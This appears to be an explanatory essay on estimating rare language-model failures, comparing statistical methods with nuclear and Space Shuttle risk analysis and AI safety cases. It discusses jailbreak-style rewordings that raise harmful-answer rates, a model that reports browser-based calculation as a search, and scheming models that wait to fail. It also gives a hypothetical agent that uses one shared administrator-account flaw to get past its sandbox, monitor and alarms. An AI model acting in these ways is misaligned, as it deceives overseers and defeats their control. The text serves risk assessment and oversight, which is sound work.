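A test that records only passes and failures doesn't show how likely a model was to fail. Language models normally pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. A single refusal of a dangerous request could come from a model that would refuse a billion times in a row or from one that would comply on the fiftieth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

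If an assessor can measure how close each refusal came to failure, she can try to estimate a failure rate that is too low to measure by counting failures.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave over tens of thousands of queries from its behaviour on a few hundred. Their method works like this:

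1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Rank the queries by p. Among 1,000 queries, the highest p is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is the level that one in 100 reaches. Q(n) stands for the level that one query in n reaches.
3. Convert the ten highest values into scores, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the scores against ln n.
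4. Extend the line to the number of queries in the planned deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which implies that

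−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β),

where the fit supplies C and β. Their reason for expecting this family is partly an analogy with the way a model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it for longer. The main support for it is therefore whether the forecasts come true.

An assessor can use the curve to forecast the worst query's elicitation probability, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, or the chance that at least one of n queries gets a bad answer when the model answers each once. Claim A is closest to the third. The worst query matters too, because a user who finds a prompt that works one time in ten can repeat it until it works.

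Most of the experiments were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this quantity, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

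The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these misses involved probabilities so small that the absolute error was negligible, but a safety case relies on small probabilities.

A more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to about a factor of 1.5, although these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and much higher probabilities. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no sampled query produced the keyword more than half the time but a later one did.

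No forecast reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond its sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because curves that agree over one range can diverge quickly beyond it.

### Two curves through the same points

In an invented example, an assessor tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10 million. Let Q be the elicitation probability that one in n queries reaches. A Gumbel curve in which −ln Q falls by an eighth whenever n grows tenfold fits both points. So does a power law in which Q grows tenfold whenever n does.

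| Queries | Worst query, Gumbel curve | Worst query, power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 10 | 140 |

Between 100 and 1,000 queries the curves never differ by more than 4%, so ten noisy points can't distinguish them, but at a billion queries they differ by more than a hundredfold. The power law can't hold beyond 10 billion queries, where its predicted probability reaches 1, but the sample doesn't rule it out before then.

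A larger test might not show which curve is right either. At a million queries, a thousand times the original sample, the two forecasts differ only about fivefold, so both could count as accurate to within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues suggest checking the fit of each extreme-value family and adding uncertainty estimates. A developer who uses such a forecast in a safety case should also report the highest forecast from the curves that fit, because the choice of curve can affect the result more than the data does.

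### Making failures common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolating along a curve. The assessor deliberately samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then reduces the weight of each failure to correct for this. If x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is the average of

(p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if x is a failure, 0 otherwise).

In the earlier log of 10 million conversations, 2,500 users sought dangerous help and five received it. If software can pick out those 2,500 conversations, graders can read them along with 2,500 of the others. Conversations with these users make up half of this sample but only 1 in 4,000 of the log, so each gets a weight of 1/2,000. Five failures then give an estimate of 5 / (2,000 × 5,000), or 1 in 2 million, which matches the earlier answer but requires reading only 5,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

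The method is unbiased, so its errors average out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose one in 100,000 of the other conversations also produces a dangerous answer. The true rate is then about ten times Claim A's limit. The 2,500 other conversations in the sample would contain no failure about 98% of the time, so the assessor would most likely still report a rate of around 1 in 2 million. Importance sampling is efficient only if she already knows roughly where to find the failures.

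Angell and colleagues apply the method to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to make a version that complies with harmful requests more readily. They then sample from this version and weight each answer by how much less probable it is under the original model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to get matching results, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's weights, and they compared it with only 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to verify estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

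*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a related method that learns which inputs are likely to cause errors and samples more of them. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the estimates had a relative standard error of about 1%. Among models that scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4. A developer could use estimates this precise to compare two candidate models, even if neither estimate reached the rates that most concern the assessor.

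Another approach, called splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure from the rates of increasingly severe ones. If one prompt in ten gets an answer above some level of severity, one in ten of those gets an answer above a higher level, and so on for five levels, then the most severe answers have a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Each step needs only a modest sample, because the tester makes small changes to the worst prompts found so far and keeps those whose answers stay above the current level.

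*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the internals of those two. It tested all twelve models for excessively long answers and the open models for repetitive ones. Length is a convenient measure because a very long answer is an extreme case of a fairly long one. Danger is harder to put on a scale, and a prompt that elicits a weapon recipe may not resemble one that elicits a mildly careless answer. Splitting can also be noisy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimates of around 1 in 10,000 often had a spread larger than the estimate itself.

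Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from the vocabulary of a separate model, and their estimates varied substantially when they used a different model. They therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Claim A is about conversations with the general public, so an assessor could not use those probabilities to judge it.

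### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling and splitting both have to find some failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but tiny ones by current standards, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as fragments of code, and a "failure" was the model choosing a particular next token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so direct sampling would usually have found no failures.

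The study tested two kinds of importance sampling. One raised the frequency of individual input tokens that made the target more likely, and it worked better on the smaller models. The other changed an input one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that together made the target more likely. It worked better on the larger models, where such interactions are probably more important.

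The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates how often such activations would produce the target. In the better version, Wu and Hilton split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs.

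Both kinds of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation on average, and all three methods beat direct sampling. But Wu and Hilton give an example where importance sampling would fail. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

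The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more broadly that a red team (people or programs that try to make a model misbehave) can search only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and that users may search with more resources. It therefore proposes treating the red team's procedure as a source of random inputs and estimating how likely it is to produce a catastrophic one, even if it never has. For example, suppose an action is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by searching.

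The approach matters most for scheming. A model that passes every test could still be scheming, but even a careful schemer should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. The Center argues that a schemer is therefore far more likely than an honest model to behave catastrophically in tests, because such actions are too complex to happen by accident. An estimate of that probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still distinguish the two.

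Even a crude estimate is hard to obtain. If the 20 features usually activate together, the true probability could be close to 1 in 100 instead of 10^−40. The Center describes a network that computes the same complicated quantity twice and checks that the results match. The results always match, but a method that models one layer at a time would treat them as unrelated and put the chance of a match at 50%. The overall approach also needs a detector with some chance of recognizing a catastrophic action. The Center acknowledges that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

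Later work has narrowed that gap, at least for small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the activations instead. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A regulator might prefer that bias, even though it would mean rejecting some safe models. These results don't yet show that activation extrapolation works on a frontier model.

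### Checking a forecast at a larger scale

A developer can publish a forecast based on 1,000 queries, then run 100,000 queries and compare the results with the forecast. This tests the forecasting method even when the final claim can't be tested. An assessor can then apply a linking rule to the method's record. If each forecast had an 86% chance of falling within a factor of ten of the observed result, three or more of four independent forecasts would miss that range only about 1% of the time. Three misses in four would therefore be good grounds for rejecting the claimed accuracy.

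OpenAI has compared similar forecasts with real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. Software graded the new answers for unwanted behaviour. After release, the same software measured how often the behaviour occurred in real conversations. Across 60 comparisons involving three models, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

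The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried the simple forecast that each of 20 behaviours would stay as common as in the previous model. Their simulation was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of the 20, but not overall. It did better on the behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half, where a forecast is most useful, and was more accurate on 8 of those 11. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real tools.

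Williams and colleagues froze the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the results, but they had changed their software after the model's release. An assessor would also want the software frozen before release. She might want to repeat the exercise herself, but this is difficult because production conversations are private. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful to an outsider.

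This simulation counts failures directly, so it can't measure the rates of the rarest ones. OpenAI says the lowest rate it can practically measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages, five times Claim A's limit. To estimate lower rates, a developer could fit a tail curve to the simulated conversations, publish the forecast and check it against the first months of real use. That would test the curve on real conversations, though only over the range of failure rates that those months covered.

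### What a successful check leaves out

A forecast can be right at 100,000 queries and wrong at a billion if the failures at the larger scale have a different cause. Suppose one query in 10 million contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. About 99% of samples of 100,000 queries would not include the phrase, so the check would probably succeed. Over a billion queries, the model would still fail about 100 times because of the phrase, which had no effect on the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

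The check can also miss grading errors. If the same software grades the sample and the real conversations, it can overlook the same share of dangerous answers in each, and the forecast will still match the measured outcome.

Rare failures are harder to estimate when people adapt their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that no attackers adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, a rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A user who found that wording would need about 700 attempts on average to get a harmful answer, instead of 200 billion. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk among unseen rewordings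 from the ones they had tested, but the same model had written both groups. An attacker has no reason to use only wordings that model would write, and can share any that work.

The model could also choose when to fail. The Alignment Research Center describes a scheming model that waits for an input it expects to encounter in the world but that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a hard cryptographic puzzle. If the distribution leaves out this input, even an accurate estimate of the probability of failure on that distribution will miss the danger.

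Some harms arise only from several outputs together. A user could ask 40 innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers into something dangerous, or an agent could plant a back door through a dozen code changes that each look harmless. Wu and Hilton studied failures that were single tokens, and OpenAI's simulation regenerates one answer at a time. Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends importance sampling to longer conversations, but it requires a model of how users respond and multiplies the weights from each turn. If the weight were 3 at every turn, the product after 20 turns would be about 3.5 billion, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate.

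Even a perfect estimate for single answers would leave most of Claim B unresolved. Suppose a developer shows that its model gives dangerous help once in a billion conversations, and the developer expects 10 billion conversations in a year. About ten people would receive such help. To keep the chance of a catastrophe from this source alone below 1 in 10,000, the chance that each of them goes on to kill more than 1,000 people must be below about 1 in 100,000. That chance depends on what they want, what else they need and who might stop them, and sampling the model's answers can't measure any of these.

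## Testing the parts of the calculation

If nobody can observe how often dangerous help leads to mass deaths, an assessor has to calculate it. Engineers have long done this for accidents they have never seen. They break each accident into steps that happen often enough to count, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates.

### Event trees and fault trees

The best-known example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. American power reactors of the type it covered had together run for about 200 years without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, that record alone could show only that a reactor's yearly chance of a melt was below about 1 in 67. Rasmussen's team calculated that the chance was about 1 in 20,000.

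The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the pump faults, valve faults and human errors that could cause it.

In a much simplified, invented reactor, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the fuel melts if the emergency cooling then fails. The cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if a valve sticks. Each pump fails one time in 100, and the valve sticks one time in 10,000.

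- Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000
- Cooling fails: 1 in 10,000 + 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 5,000
- Pipe breaks and cooling fails: 1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 5 million per year

Engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, but they could never measure the 1 in 5 million directly.

Multiplying along a path is valid only if each number is the chance of failure given everything that has already gone wrong. Multiplying the two pumps' ordinary failure rates assumes that the pumps fail independently. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history of Rasmussen's project, gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten comes from a mistake that disables both, the pumps fail together about one time in 925 instead of one in 10,000, which makes a melt about six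 times as likely.

Estimates made before the study show how much this can matter. Officials had polled experts, who suggested that the chance of a severe accident was about one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the officials admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. In 1965 a contractor calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10^16 per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would typically run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, recognized that the contractor could not estimate common causes well, and did not publish the results.

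Rasmussen's team devoted an appendix to common causes. But when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassessed five plants in 1990, it acknowledged that engineers had discovered mechanisms and dependencies that they had recognized less well in 1975.

### One cause that defeats every barrier

Claim B, which limits the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, could rest on a similar calculation. Suppose that once a year an AI agent attempts something that would cause a catastrophe if it succeeded. The agent has to get past four barriers:

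- a sandbox that cuts it off from the internet
- a permission system that limits what it can change
- a monitor that pauses suspicious activity
- an engineer who responds to alarms

If each barrier fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. Testers can check a one-in-ten failure rate with a few hundred staged attempts per barrier.

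Now suppose that 1% of the time, a configuration mistake gives agents an administrator account. With that account, an agent can open the sandbox, grant itself permissions, switch off the monitor and mute the alarm. The chance of a catastrophe becomes

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100. The original answer was wrong by a factor of a hundred, and tests of the separate barriers would barely reveal it. The mistake raises each barrier's failure rate only from 10% to 10.9%, and testers would need about 7,000 attempts per barrier to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If they ran every test while the configuration was correct, they would never detect it.

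Adding another barrier hardly helps if the same mistake defeats it too:

| How often the shared cause is present | Catastrophe, four barriers | Catastrophe, five barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% of the time | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |

To support Claim B, the developer would have to show that any shared cause is about as rare as the catastrophe is claimed to be. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with separately written programs.

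Testing all the barriers together avoids having to assume that they fail independently. If testers staged 30,000 attempts at random times and none got through, the rule of three would put the failure rate of the whole system below 1 in 10,000. That is a lot of attempts, especially if an engineer has to respond to the alarms, but it is far less work than watching for 30,000 years. The result also depends on how closely the staged attempts resemble what a capable agent would try. An easier precaution is to list what each barrier relies on, such as an account, a power supply or a language model, and look for anything that appears more than once.

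### Counting core melts

In 1978, before an accident had tested the Reactor Safety Study, a review group under the physicist Hal Lewis praised its methods but found that its summary overstated the conclusions. According to Bartel, the group thought that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainties and had not properly treated fires, earthquakes and human error. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

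Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, which mechanical failures and human mistakes had made worse. Rasmussen's team had found that small losses of coolant were more important than people had thought. The trees had therefore pointed to the right kind of accident, even if the overall probability was wrong.

Whether the probability was wrong depends on how people count accidents and which reactors they include. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The count of three treats the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 as one accident. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, gives 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors,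 which have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,000 or more reactor-years.

The table shows the probability of at least that many melts if they occur independently. The last column uses a rate five times higher, because the study allowed for an error of about that factor in its accident probabilities.

| Melts counted | Reactor-years | If the rate is 1 in 20,000 | If the rate is 1 in 4,000 |
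|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (American water-cooled reactors) | 4,000 | 18% | 63% |
| 3 (Fukushima as one event) | 12,500 | 2.6% | 60% |
| 5 (Fukushima as three) | 12,500 | 0.05% | 21% |
| 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 3 billion | 0.1% |

An assessor using a 5% rule would keep the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 with the American count and reject it with any of the others. If she allowed for the fivefold error, she would reject it only with the count of 11.

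Several of these counts are defensible. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they were hardly independent trials, but the study's figure was a rate per reactor, which supports counting each one. Rose and Sweeting discuss this problem in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* and also ask whether the known accidents are a random sample. The cutoff date also matters. American reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so stopping the count that day gives a probability of 2% instead of 18%.

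The definition of an accident is uncertain too. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed the historical record because no authoritative public one existed. For a sample of five random years, it estimated a 14% chance of an accident at level 7, the highest on the international severity scale, and a 67% chance of at least one at level 4 or above.

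Most statisticians who have compared the industry's calculations with the record think they are too optimistic. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that such studies have "almost universally" found that the calculations dramatically underestimate the risk. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, rejects the industry's figures at a very high confidence level, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between regions and over time. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later directed the Commission's research, disagrees about the 1975 study. In Bartel's history, he calls its accident frequencies "more or less right" and says it missed no important sequence of failures.

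The dispute matters much less for lower calculated rates. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of even three melts in 12,500 reactor-years would be about 1 in 3 million, and the chance of the single American melt would be about 1 in 250. In its 1990 reassessment, the Commission advised caution about any calculated core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000, because the analysis might have left something out. The record seems to support that caution. Trees can plausibly support an estimate of around 1 in 10,000 for a machine that engineers understand well, but a calculated figure of 1 in a million deserves little trust.

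### The Space Shuttle

NASA's record is easier to count because everyone agrees on what a flight is and whether the Shuttle came back. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, reported that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

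At the managers' rate, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 1 in 1.1 million. At the engineers' rate, it is 39%. Observing exactly two losses favours the engineers' figure by a likelihood ratio of about 260,000. The first loss, on the 25th flight, was already strong evidence against the managers' rate, which implied only a 1 in 4,000 chance of a loss within 25 flights.

The engineers had no long record of Shuttle flights either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this to answer the claim that nobody can estimate AI risk without large statistical trials. It argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, since doing nothing is also a choice. But the Shuttle engineers could draw on related evidence. Feynman described a review of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24.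 Although those rockets were less advanced than the Shuttle's boosters, anyone who thought the Shuttle was thousands of times safer needed a very good reason.

The managers' mistake is not evidence against fault trees. According to Bartel, NASA had tried them in the 1960s and backed away because the numbers they produced were so uncertain.

### Checking the tree with near misses

Waiting for accidents is a slow way to test a tree, and the accidents do harm. Events that come before the harm, called precursors, happen more often and can provide some of the same information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed precursors at American plants since 1979. After an incident, analysts mark the failed parts as failed in the plant's tree and recalculate the chance of core damage. They treat the incident as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

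Suppose a pipe breaks in the invented reactor and one pump fails, but the other pump prevents a melt. Once the first pump had failed, the chance of a melt was about 1 in 100, so the incident counts as a hundredth of a melt. Analysts can add up these fractions over many plants and compare the total with the number of melts calculated from the trees.

This is only a partial check, because the fractions come from the trees. If one pump failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both pumps, the incident should count as about a tenth of a melt. A more direct test compares how often partial failures occur with the frequency calculated from the tree. The table makes this comparison for 10,000 attempts against the four barriers that support Claim B, with a shared cause present 1% of the time.

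| Where the attempt ends | Independent barriers | Cause defeats the first three | Cause defeats all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 9,000 | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Permission system | 900 | 891 | 891 |
| Monitor | 90 | 89 | 89 |
| Engineer | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 11 | 101 |

If the shared cause defeats only the first three barriers, the engineer has to stop 11 times as many attempts as the tree predicts. There are about nine of these near misses for every catastrophe, so the developer would probably get a warning. But if the cause defeats all four barriers, near misses occur almost exactly as often as the tree predicts. A log showing the expected number of near misses is therefore weak evidence against the kind of shared cause that would do the most damage.

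Nuclear plants have had warnings of the more detectable kind. In March 1975 a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned through cables shared by several safety systems and disabled the emergency cooling, but operators found another way to keep the fuel covered with water. NASA also had warnings, since hot gas had damaged the booster seals on flights before *Challenger* and foam had hit the Shuttle on flights before *Columbia*, but managers explained these events away.

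An AI developer could collect similar evidence by recording which barriers failed in each incident and which one stopped it. A record showing only that an attack was blocked would be useless for this test.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A tree can also be wrong because of a mistake that nobody has thought to put in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it is really giving the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

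P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

This is the same averaging that combines the probability stated in a claim with an assessor's confidence in that claim. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

The second half of the formula sets a minimum for the total risk, so tightening a claim achieves little while doubts about the argument remain. For Claim B, a 1% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw, multiplied by a 1% chance of a catastrophe that year if it does, gives 1 in 10,000, which is the entire limit.

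The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much greater than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments go wrong. Under one statistical model, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Medical staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, despite the danger to patients. These are rough comparisons for a safety case, which may get more checking than an ordinary paper but is often much longer.

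The safety argument for an earlier American collider is a closer comparison. It had about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction. Their estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the risk was underestimated.

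Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. A missing branch in a tree is an error in the model. They give the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An outside reviewer who checked only the designers' arithmetic would not have found the omission.

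When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument tends to raise the estimate, because nearly every alternative is higher. If the argument gave 50%, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would rise to about one in 10 million.

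The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea of this chance for the Large Hadron Collider. They calculated that if the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could fairly reply that a flaw in a safety proof doesn't make the collider dangerous. The floor is therefore a guess, and reasonable assessors could set it at very different levels.

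The formula is still useful for deciding what work to do next. Once the calculated risk is below the floor, the developer gains almost nothing by reducing it further and would do better to find a separate argument for the same conclusion. For the collider, physicists argued that any black holes would decay, that black holes which didn't decay would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But separate arguments help only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the same team built two arguments on the same tests, and each has a 1% chance of error, the chance that both are wrong is higher than 1 in 10,000.

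### Confidence in the parts of a safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident an assessor should be in an argument by multiplying her confidence in each of its parts. They used a fragment of a published template for an AI safety case. The fragment's conclusion is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components. Three are claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model, three are assurances that the evidence for those claims is suitable, and one is the assumption that the claims are enough to establish the conclusion.

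All seven have to hold. If they are independent and the assessor is equally confident in each, 95% confidence overall requires

p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

She therefore needs to be 99.3% confident, for example, that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. A full safety case with 100 components would need 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and the overall confidence came to only 20%.

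They compared this with a method that adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The two methods give almost the same answer when the doubts are small, but with the less demanding figures the second gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. The second method gives a lower limit on confidence without assuming independence.

Assuming independence tends to make a safety case look worse than it is, whereas it makes a set of barriers look better. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of seven independent claims, she should be only 70% confident that all are true. But if her doubt about every claim is the same one, such as whether the company is honest, she can be 95% confident in the whole set. The calculation also penalizes thorough developers, because every extra claim they state openly lowers the overall confidence. An assessor can adjust for this by hand, but then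 the result depends on her judgement again.

Each component still needs a number. For doubts about the safety case, Barrett and colleagues got their numbers from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each given a job title such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final average gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least.

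Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on these than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also tended to avoid extreme probabilities. They then asked it about eight possible flaws in the safety case. It rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely and the eighth, that models scheme and get around their training, 19% likely. When they repeated the process ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

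That makes the estimates reproducible, but not necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, even if they have different job titles, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The test on Metaculus questions also can't support the confidence levels that the safety case needs. Even if the panel had given all 100 events a probability of 99.3% and every one had happened, the rule of three would only put its error rate below 3%. Showing an error rate below 0.7% would take about 430 such questions with no errors, and they would have to resemble questions about AI safety. Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the method preliminary and suggest adding human experts.

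### Quantitative models of AI risk

Other researchers want to build full event trees for AI, from the first hazard to the final harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain how to adapt the nuclear industry's methods in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because developers write safety cases to defend a conclusion, not to set out every way that harm could occur. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to model systemic risks, so regulators may soon see many more of these calculations.

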